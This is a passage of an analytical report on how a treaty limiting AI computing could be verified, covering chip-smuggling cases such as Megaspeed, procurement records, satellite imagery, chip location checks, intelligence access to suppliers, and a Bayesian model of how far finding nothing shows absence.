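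ChinaTalk's figures also show how much honest sales records reduce uncertainty. Its 90% range for smuggled chips is 193,500 to 1.3 million H100e, so the top is nearly seven times the bottom. For chips that China bought legally from foreign companies, the range is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, with the top about 1.4 times the bottom, because those companies publish accounts.

### What open records in China contain

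Analysts at C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched documents for evidence of smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes three pathways they found, each through a different kind of record.

Chinese government procurement records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes some of the contracts. A state research institute for communications bought four A100s, which have been restricted since 2022, for a "refined communications management platform". The seller was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal by remote control. Often the chips were one item in a large order for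 many products from several makers, and regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia products handled the deal.

The second pathway, identified from Southeast Asian trade data, consisted of 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. For the third, C4ADS used company registers to trace who ultimately owns Megaspeed, a large importer in Singapore, and found a complicated network of owners who may have ties to China.

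Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the flow, since they come from six months of government records and count only chips that a document names. The first two pathways total about $15 million, around 0.6% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone, so an investigator who had only these records would have concluded that smuggling was a minor problem.

Other Chinese records show bigger purchases. Invoices held by China's tax authority show that Sharetronic, which sells and rents servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. That is six times the value of everything C4ADS had counted. The invoices didn't specify which chips were inside, but American rules restricted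 every version of those servers.

The Chinese military has also been surprisingly open about its procurement. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found 374 companies supplying or buying restricted Nvidia chips. Many notices named the product and appeared on the military's own procurement site. In an earlier search for the New York Times, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers already on an American blacklist for supporting China's military.

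A covert project is unlikely to be this open about its purchases. These buyers were not breaking Chinese law, and their own procurement rules required them to publish the notices. If China signed a limit on AI computing and meant to cheat, it could quickly take the relevant notices offline.

### What prosecutors have found

Court papers are the best evidence of how suppliers behave when somebody deceives them. In the largest case, federal prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of sending $2.5 billion of servers towards China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, according to Fortune (2026).

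Epoch AI notes that the only servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China were $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the buyer had far too little space to store or use what it ordered. A supplier, or a monitor with access to the supplier's order book, could in principle have discovered this by asking where the buyer's data centre was. The Commerce Department put shipments to the buyer on hold at some point, but the public learned of the case only much later.

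The Hao Global case, which The Wire China reconstructs from court documents, is smaller and clearer. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. When Lenovo's compliance team asked who would use them, Hao Global's representative named an American customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. According to the plea deal, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

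So the supplier asked the right question but accepted a false answer. Another broker's order, worth $120 million, was large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to see the equipment installed. Epoch AI still counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled. Checks like these probably deter amateurs, but a buyer who can rent a hall for a week can pass them.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say in a joint statement that they have charged seventeen people in six investigations since the second Trump administration began. More investigations have followed abroad or are under way. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

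### Megaspeed

The most instructive case is that of Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023 and registered in Singapore that rents out AI computing from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers have included the Chinese company Alibaba. American rules allowed this as long as the chips stayed outside China. The case has not led to a conviction and may never do so.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data from the two countries cited in Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 50,000 chips not included in that count are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Wasil and colleagues propose this customs comparison for an AI treaty, and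 journalists carried it out with commercial data and no legal powers.

But a gap in the count doesn't show where the chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. American inspectors who visited in late 2024 found Megaspeed servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Unopened servers could explain part of a shortfall, but they could equally well have been waiting to be shipped elsewhere. In early 2026 Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks and no AI chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, November 2026).

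The American government noticed Megaspeed before the press did. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

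The question is still open eighteen months after that visit. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Singapore's police have found no offence so far and are still investigating (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry was only then checking with its customs service whether the local unit, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). The United States has since put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, and the company that housed its servers has cut ties (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026).

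Nvidia was better placed than anyone to see a problem because it had the sales records, access to the sites and engineers who could count servers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, adds that he has "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that he said at the same hearing that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also earned billions from Megaspeed, and a monitor that relied on suppliers to report problems would have to take such income into account.

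The slowness of the case looks bad for supplier monitoring, but monitoring under a treaty need not be this slow. Prosecutors must prove that particular people committed a crime, whereas an inspection agency would need only an unexplained gap of 50,000 chips to demand a visit. It could have found that gap in the customs data within weeks. However, it would not have been allowed to follow the chips into China unless China had agreed to that beforehand.

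### The racks in Shanghai

Some restricted hardware surfaced in China in November 2026, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a local bank and pledged its equipment as security. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators gave the equipment's serial number, which belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency.

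*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a data centre with links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. It quotes Shuoyao describing its own ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Exporting Blackwell chips to China has always required a licence. Jensen Huang once said racks of these chips were too big to smuggle, since each is about the size of a large fridge and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

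Shuoyao's lender submitted its documents in November 2026, and Bloomberg published in the same month. Kezhan took out its loan in late 2025, so the public learned of its server about a year after a document described it, which is too late for timely detection. Neither delivery date is public, but the equipment must have arrived before anyone could pledge it, so the time from delivery to publication was at least this long in both cases.

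Stan reports that Bloomberg used the rack's serial number to trace the machine to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A manufacturer that keeps proper records can say who bought a given unit, and an investigator can then follow it through the resellers one by one. The German tank analysts used serial numbers to count production, but this one connected a Shanghai bank loan to a foreign supplier. That would be a good reason for an AI agreement to require permanent serial numbers on whole racks as well as on chips.

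One rack is a tiny part of the example site, however. If each of its chips has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, the rack amounts to 180 H100e, and the site would need about 2,800 such racks. The journalists found the rack through a filing made because its owner was short of cash and a lender wanted security. A facility that a government paid for outright would create no such filing.

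### What satellites add

Investigators can use satellite images instead of supplier records, without needing suppliers to cooperate. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this approach on two large sites whose locations were already public.

Khazna, the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows builders still laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. Images can therefore show that a company has exaggerated its progress. Presumably they could show equally well that a company was still building after it claimed to have stopped.

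At the Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the study identifies three electrical substations. The local utility had published the capacity of one as 150 megawatts. Another looked about the same size, so the author inferred that its capacity was also 150 megawatts, which matched figures from the utility later. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site of about 300 megawatts. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the owner had applied for only 15. The owner began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

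Both tests began with a known address. FAS says it may not be feasible to find large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but an analyst couldn't have worked out from it what was planned. Overhead images don't show chips or indoor chillers. Cloud hides some regions for long periods, some Amazon designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and smaller data centres fit inside ordinary buildings. Thermal cameras may help. A British company launched one in March 2026 that can resolve details of 3.5 metres, which is enough to show a warm roof, though a warm roof could also belong to an aluminium smelter.

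Epoch AI's map of AI data centres, which combines images with permits and company statements, covered little more than a dozen sites when it launched in November 2025. It now covers 99, but these account for less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, even though most owners are not hiding their sites. Some of the missing capacity belongs to companies that have never announced a site, or is in sites too small for the method to cover. The map's gaps are therefore little evidence of secret facilities, but a building's absence from the map is also only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

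Analysts could get a site's address from supplier records, as with the nine transformers ordered for the Chinese smelter. With an address, they can buy a few dozen satellite images for thousands of dollars and monitor construction there. Searching a whole country for a building that may look like a warehouse costs far more and may find nothing.

### Trackers and location checks

Suppliers can also mark goods before shipping them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. A source told Reuters that one 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and small ones inside the packaging and the servers. Resellers had learned to look for the trackers and remove them.

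A tracker reports within hours, while a loan filing may take a year. But officials used trackers only on selected shipments, which means they already suspected the buyers. Trackers can therefore confirm a suspicion and show where the equipment went. They work only on equipment that passes through a cooperative country, which excludes Huawei servers sent from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre.

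Nvidia has started to build a similar check into its products. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that the requirement has no start date. If all of those chips were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, roughly 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

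The usual way to check a chip's location is to time a message to it. A trusted server sends a question, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes $t$ milliseconds has come from a chip at most

$$D = 100\,t \ \text{kilometres}$$

away. Slow networks make a chip seem further off than it is, and several servers together can narrow the area. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, citing the website Tech Times. That is ample for telling Malaysia from Shanghai. It can't reliably distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor, or two data centres in the same city, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

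Nvidia supports the signed replies only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so they would not cover the H100s and H200s that smugglers favoured in 2024. A capable adversary could also make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, presumably by extracting its signing key and replying from a permitted site. More simply, the owner of a hidden facility could disconnect it from the internet. A monitor would then know how many chips were missing but not where they were. That would still be better than in the Megaspeed case, where the count depended on visits. The Chinese government has objected to tracking features in American chips, so it might not let Chinese companies buy hardware that has them.

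### Why a state project would leave less behind

The cases above show that people can find hidden AI hardware through its suppliers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Ruggles and Brodie could check the estimates of German tank production against Germany's own records. Nobody has comparable records for smuggled chips, so it is unclear whether investigators have found a tenth of the trade or most of it. Any estimate of the probability that nothing is hidden is at least as uncertain as that share.

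A large covert project might be easier to catch than smugglers are. One on the scale of the example site would need more hardware than all the documented smuggling cases combined, and Supermicro and Megaspeed, the only cases on Epoch AI's list involving more than 10,000 chips, did attract attention. But the list can't include large schemes that investigators missed. If 660,000 H100e did reach China, they need between 0.7 and 1.1 gigawatts of power at the rates used earlier for B200s and H100s, yet only a small part of them has been publicly located. Their owners may have scattered them among hundreds of ordinary data centres. Still, nobody found them by tracing transformers or chillers, and the published investigations give no sign that anybody tried.

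Smugglers also have to deal with strangers. Dealers have to advertise, as Epoch AI points out, which is why reporters could count them. Epoch AI adds that journalists have more trouble learning about schemes that the end user arranges internally. Each smuggled chip has to pass through a foreign manufacturer, a foreign buyer who lies about its use, and customs services in two or three countries, and any of them may keep a record that an American investigator can get.

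A state that used its own suppliers could avoid most of this. ChinaTalk bases its estimate of China's domestic chips largely on company reports, and considers it more reliable than its estimate for smuggling. That is reasonable today, while Chinese chipmakers want investors to know how much they sell. If the government told Huawei to leave the example site's chips out of its accounts, the estimate would drop, and an outsider would have no foreign invoice, customs entry or licence application to check it against. There would not need to be a loan filing either if the state budget paid for the site.

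## Human and cyber intelligence inside the supply chain

A state-controlled factory can leave nine transformers out of its report to foreign inspectors, but its staff still need to know what to build and where to send it, so the true order exists somewhere inside the factory. A monitor with an informant on the staff, or access to the factory's computers, could read that order and avoid the main weakness of monitoring by consent, which is that it relies on the factory to report honestly. Whether a state may lawfully do this is a separate question.

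Secret access would add five kinds of record to what investigators find in the open.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | Equipment, sizes, dates and changes of plan | The buyer may be a front company |
| Site drawings | Power demand, hall layout, density of the racks | The owner may never build the design |
| Delivery addresses | Where the equipment goes | A port or warehouse may be only the first stop |
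| Staff rosters | Who worked at a site, in what trade, for how long | The site may appear only under a code name |
| Payments | One payer behind several front companies | A state bank may pay for thousands of projects |

Drawings are the strongest evidence, because they show whether the racks are too dense for ordinary computing. Only a few firms hold the drawings, though, and a state hiding a project would choose those firms most carefully. Delivery addresses should be easier to get, since every supplier and haulier needs one, and a monitor can use them to decide where to point a satellite.

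A supplier's order book gives the earliest warning, usually a year or more before a large transformer arrives. In the Shanghai case, a bank's filing revealed the rack of restricted chips only after the rack had arrived.

A firm's private records are also more trustworthy than its statements to inspectors, because it relies on them to do its work. A transformer of this size weighs about a hundred tonnes, so the supplier needs an accurate delivery address. But the records cover only what affects the supplier's own job, such as the voltage and the address, and may not reveal what the building is for.

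### The Tinners and the Khan network

The best-documented case of spying inside a procurement network is the CIA's recruitment of the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who made parts for A. Q. Khan. Khan had promised Libya a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1970s and later brought in his sons, Urs and Marco. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report from the family's trial that a CIA front company signed a $1 million contract with them on June 18, 2003. The CIA also bought valves that the family had made for Khan's network and could no longer sell, though Marco complained that it hadn't paid in full.

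One of the Tinners supervised production at the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya. According to a press account that OODA Loop summarises, the CIA had penetrated this factory, and American satellites followed a shipment from there to Dubai. Shipping records would have been little help in finding the shipment. The Daily Herald's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that somebody in Dubai relabelled the goods "used machinery", and that the manifest of the BBC China, the German ship that carried them onwards, didn't list them.

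On October 4, 2003, the United States had the ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy, with help from the German government and the shipping company. The ship had been less than two days from Libya. By one account that RUSI repeats, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. The five containers held thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya had already been in secret talks with the United States and Britain for about six months, and it publicly gave up its weapons programmes that December.

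Even with this access, the CIA and its partners missed a lot. The seized load was the fourth from the Malaysian factory. IAEA officials said the searchers had missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, Arms Control Today reported. Those parts came from Turkey and reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya itself reported them, according to Business Recorder.

Meanwhile, a workshop in South Africa was building a system to run 1,000 centrifuges. The authorities raided it only after the seizure in Italy gave them a lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. One of the Tinners' companies had invoiced the South African branch for valves. A monitor could use such an invoice to trace one supplier from another, but it's unclear whether the CIA saw this one before the raid.

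It is also unclear how quickly the spying produced results. Friedrich's testimony suggested that the family began working for the CIA only in 2003. In that case, the agency went from a contract to a seized shipment in three and a half months, which would be fast enough to catch an AI facility under construction. Earlier press reports said Urs had started around 2000 or 2001. If so, the CIA had a source inside the network for two or three years while parts kept reaching Libya.

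Diplomats in Vienna gave a different account of the seizure, telling the Mail & Guardian that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had given the shipment away as a gesture of goodwill. The CIA's recruitment of the Tinners isn't in doubt, but it doesn't prove that they supplied the tip.

The network's sales were also weak evidence of what Libya could do with its purchases. American agencies correctly judged what equipment Libya had, but were less successful at judging how well Libya could use it. RUSI notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. A monitor relying on an AI supplier's order book could similarly misjudge the capability of a data centre whose owner lacks the engineers to run it.

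### The Swiss prosecution and the destroyed files

Swiss prosecutors opened a case against the Tinner brothers in October 2004 and added their father the following year. In the summer of 2007, the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue offences connected with any help the family had given to foreign services. Prosecutors therefore could not establish whether the Tinners had helped to uncover the Libyan programme, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011).

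That November, the government ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the family, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. It said the files included nuclear weapon plans that might fall into the wrong hands. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, judged the order disproportionate. The United States had suggested handing the weapon plans to a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep access to them, but the government never considered this offer.

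The journalist Douglas Frantz gave NBC Bay Area a less flattering explanation for the American pressure. He said the CIA feared the prosecution of six officers who had recruited the family and secretly entered Marco's apartment. He also said it wanted to hide how many nuclear secrets the network had sold while the CIA was watching.

International inspectors had wanted the files as a record of the family's business dealings, according to The Tech's *At U.S. Prodding, Switzerland Destroyed Kahn Network Data* (2008). Some copies survived in archives and with the IAEA and foreign governments, but others were permanently lost.

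The surviving copies were enough for a plea bargain in September 2012, in which the Tinners admitted helping Libya's weapons programme but served no more time in prison. According to Swissinfo, the government kept copies of the most sensitive papers only until the judgment, then destroyed those too.

The judges didn't think the family's spying earned them much leniency. The Tinners had refused to show how much their spying helped break up the network, and the court thought they had acted mainly out of fear and a desire for money. Judges saw evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Khan's network, leaving about 3 million from all other sources, including the CIA. But Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies says NYT* reports that unnamed officials told the New York Times the CIA had paid the family $10 million over four years, some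 of it in a suitcase. Either the officials were wrong or, as the judges suspected, the Tinners had hidden money.

Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the prosecutors, still consider the recruitment far more successful than the American attempts to protect the family afterwards. The case is good evidence that a source at one supplier can expose a shipment that no public document would reveal, but not that such a source can see the whole network or that anyone outside the agency can later check how useful the source was.

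### Contractors at Natanz and access to Huawei

Iran kept the control systems at its Natanz enrichment plant off the internet, but software known as Stuxnet still got in and damaged centrifuges. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Researchers at the security firms Symantec and Kaspersky traced its early spread to five Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial control systems and centrifuge parts. These contractors had a legitimate reason to deal with the plant, which made them an indirect route into it.

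That operation was meant for sabotage, so it doesn't show how useful contractors' records would be for monitoring. But Stuxnet affected only equipment arranged as it was at Natanz, so its makers must already have known the plant in detail. How much of that knowledge came from contractors isn't public.

The Huawei case is closer to monitoring. In March 2014, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to their reports, the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, monitored its executives' communications and copied a list of about 1,400 customers. Huawei then sold mainly telecom equipment. Today, a list of its AI chip customers would be among the most useful documents an American monitor could have.

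The NSA wanted to know, among other things, whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military, and the published documents didn't answer that question. Der Spiegel also quoted an internal complaint that the agency had more data than it knew what to do with. Access to a company's records is of limited use without people who can pick out the few entries that matter. Huawei has had more than twelve years since the disclosures to improve its defences, so the old access is weak evidence of what the NSA could read now.

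### Business records and the cost of reaching them

AI seems to be making this kind of access easier. In October 2026 the security firm Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how the agents got in through weaknesses in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, and said this exposed business contacts and some account records. Cathedral did not reach the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

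For someone trying to steal an AI model, this was a failure. The information needed for supplier monitoring is much more ordinary. A transformer factory's sales system holds the customer, the specification and the delivery address, and its personnel system shows which engineers went to which site. A company usually protects its designs better than its sales contacts, and dozens of employees need the contacts every day. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software directly before it turned to the outside tools.

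Keeping access to a supplier's systems would be harder for a monitor than gaining it. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral was taking part in a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, so it did not need to stay hidden for long. A monitor would, because a covert project may place its orders over two years and the monitor would need to read the order book repeatedly during that time.

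Both companies also had an interest in how the result was presented. Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and businesses. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, thought the problem was serious and common to companies that connect outside software to their systems.

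Other evidence from 2026 points to faster attacks. In June, The Next Web (2026) carried a disputed account of a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model got into classified American systems within hours. Britain's AI Security Institute rated Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computers than any model it had tested. Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to target more than 1,200 business websites and broke into more than 100.

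That is a success rate of roughly one in twelve. A thief can settle for the hundred easiest sites, but a monitor may need the order book of one particular transformer maker. Access to a company's website also doesn't mean access to its order book, and defenders have AI too. Cheaper attacks may let an agency examine many more suppliers, but they don't guarantee access to the ones a covert project uses.

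### Why human sources may become more valuable

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, published the article in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are his own.

One argument for using human sources is that as AI makes technical spying cheap enough for everyone, an advantage will come from what only people can find out, such as a leader's intentions or information on computers with no outside connection. Another is that AI may weaken the security of electronic messages, which would make meeting in person more useful.

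His other reason is the most relevant to suppliers. Suppose a country's security service uses AI to add ten convincing fakes for every important phone call its officials make. Then only one call in eleven, or about 9%, is real. Someone who listens to all of them can't tell which, but an employee may know which calls took place. The two sources are useful together because the recording gives the content and the employee confirms that it's genuine. A security service could also fill a factory's sales system with false orders, but a clerk or a crane driver might know which transformers had really left the building.

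Mulligan also describes how AI will make human sources harder to use. Cameras and software can track people and detect unusual meetings, and AI can help a dishonest informant invent plausible reports, with photographs and documents. He argues that human information can still become more valuable even if there is less of it. This is reasonable as economics, but a monitor needs enough sources to cover the important suppliers, and a few excellent sources may all work elsewhere.

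The argument is strongest for suppliers' staff outside the suspected state. A Korean engineer who spends three weeks at a Chinese site then goes home, beyond the reach of most Chinese surveillance. Mulligan adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, which may give some of them a reason to talk. His list of AI subjects for intelligence officers includes semiconductor supply chains and evasion of export controls, but not power equipment, cooling or construction, which treaty researchers have also neglected.

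Technicians can see things that never enter a supplier's records. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that short-term local contractors routinely replace servers in data centres where several companies rent space. They worry about Chinese spying on American tenants, but the same technicians could notice an unexplained hall of AI chips in a building full of ordinary servers. This would be most useful against a project split among rented sites, because a state that owned its building could choose every technician.

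### Where secret supplier data can go wrong

A government that suspects someone is reading a factory's records can plant false ones. It might keep the real order in a second set of books, or add decoys to waste the monitor's time and provoke a false accusation. Decoys would be especially effective under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, where a couple of dozen invented orders could use up a country's yearly allowance of challenge inspections. Informants can also invent things. In 2003, American officials told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, relying heavily on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made them up.

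The best protection against planted records is to compare them with physical evidence. Nine large transformers need hundreds of tonnes of steel and copper, which somebody has to buy, and each finished unit has to leave by road, rail or water. A forger would have to make the false order book match the material purchases and the satellite images of the factory yard. This takes effort, though a state that controls the factory and its steel supplier could probably forge the paperwork.

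Dividing a project into compartments can hide it even when suppliers keep honest records. If a covert project uses a different front company for each supplier, the monitor needs access to several suppliers to see the combination of orders that reveals it. If the monitor can read the records of half the transformer makers and half the chiller makers, and the project picks its suppliers at random, the monitor will see both orders only a quarter of the time. It will see both even less often if the project avoids suppliers it thinks are compromised.

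A supplier may keep its most sensitive dealings off computers. A manager could take an order by hand and keep the only copy in a safe, so an intruder in the sales system would find no record of it. Production is harder to hide because the factory still has to schedule machines, order materials and test the finished units. An intruder who could read the records of this work might find nine transformers with no customer listed. An order for a few cooling units might not leave such a discrepancy, because the supplier can take them from stock.

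A monitor can also lose access without realising it. Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources, according to the Taipei Times (2017). Years later, American officials still disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the sources or China had broken into the system the CIA used to contact them. The loss of computer access can be harder to notice, because a company may move its important orders to a new system. The old one would still show routine sales, as it would at a supplier with nothing to hide.

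A monitor can test whether a source is reliable by checking it against orders it knows about from elsewhere. If a wind farm announces that it has bought six transformers from a factory and the stolen order book doesn't contain them, something is wrong with the access. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the access is sound, since a government could leave the public orders in place and remove only the secret ones. These failures matter most when a monitor finds no suspicious orders and has to decide how strongly that suggests there is no hidden project.

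A true finding may still be hard to use, because the accused government will want to know where the evidence came from, and other treaty members have no reason to trust a document that only one rival has seen. But showing them the factory's order book would reveal to China which computer or employee to investigate. The seizure of the BBC China avoided this problem because the United States and Britain could point to the centrifuge parts, which RUSI notes they could do without compromising some of the sources behind the discovery.

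For an AI facility, the nearest equivalent would be to use a stolen delivery address privately and then collect evidence there that others can check. Satellite images of a new substation or customs data on imported cooling equipment could support a request for inspection. But this works only if the site has signs visible from outside. If the project is inside an old smelter that already has a power supply, the images may look normal. The agency would then have to reveal how it knew or keep watching, and the project could go on installing chips while the agency decided.

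## How far silence from suppliers can establish absence

Suppose a monitor watches transformer makers, cooling firms, builders and banks for a year and finds no sign of a covert project. That is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have detected a project that existed. American agencies overlooked this when they assessed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990.

### Bayes' rule for a search that finds nothing

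Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let $q$ be the chance of a covert project before the search, and let $D$ be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the search would find a project if one existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a project is

$$P(\text{project} \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{q(1-D)}{q(1-D) + (1-q)}.$$

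The numerator is the chance that a project exists and the monitor misses it. The denominator adds the chance that no project exists, assuming for now that lawful activity never sets off an alarm.

Suppose a country has a 20% prior chance of having a hidden project, and a monitor has five channels of information, each with a 40% chance of detecting a project that exists. If the channels are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, so the detection probability is about 92%. Among 1,000 such countries, 200 would have a project, and the monitor would miss about 16 of them. It would also find nothing in the 800 countries without a project, so about 16 of the 816 countries where it finds nothing, or about 2%, would have a hidden project.

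If whatever hides a project from one channel instead hides it from all five, using five channels is no better than using one. Each channel still has a 40% chance of detecting a project, but the chance with all five is also 40%. The monitor then misses 120 of the 200 projects, and 120 of the 920 quiet countries, or 13%, are cheating.

A government might reasonably want the remaining chance of a hidden project to be below 1% before relying on an agreement. If the chance was initially 20%, that requires a 96% probability of detecting a project if one exists.

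The 20% is an assumption, and rival governments would argue about it. The two answers become 0.4% and 3% with a prior of 5%, and 7% and 38% with a prior of 50%. Readers discussing *AI 2040* with the AI Futures Project disagreed about how likely a covert project is. One thought neither Washington nor Beijing would attempt one, since both would have to fear AI to sign such a deal. Another replied that each could still gain power by secretly exceeding the limit they had set.

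The prior probability that a project exists also depends on the monitoring. A government that expects a 92% chance of being caught is less likely to start one, so watching suppliers could prevent projects without finding any. Secret access to a supplier's computers deters a government only if that government suspects it.

### Why supplier channels fail together

Real channels are somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. A simple model assumes that, if a project exists, there is a chance $s$ that its government has hidden it from all five channels at once. Otherwise, the channels detect it independently, each with a probability slightly above 40%, so that each still catches 40% of projects overall.

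| Chance that one cause defeats all five channels | Detection probability | Chance of a project after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 2% |
| 10% | 85% | 4% |
| 30% | 69% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 40% | 13% |

The detection probability can't rise above $1-s$, however many suppliers the monitor adds. If $s$, the chance of a common failure, is 30%, even a thousand more suppliers with the same weakness would leave a 7% chance that a project exists. One extra channel of ordinary quality that doesn't share the weakness would lower that to about 4%. To reach the 96% detection probability needed above, a monitor would have to believe that $s$ was below 4%.

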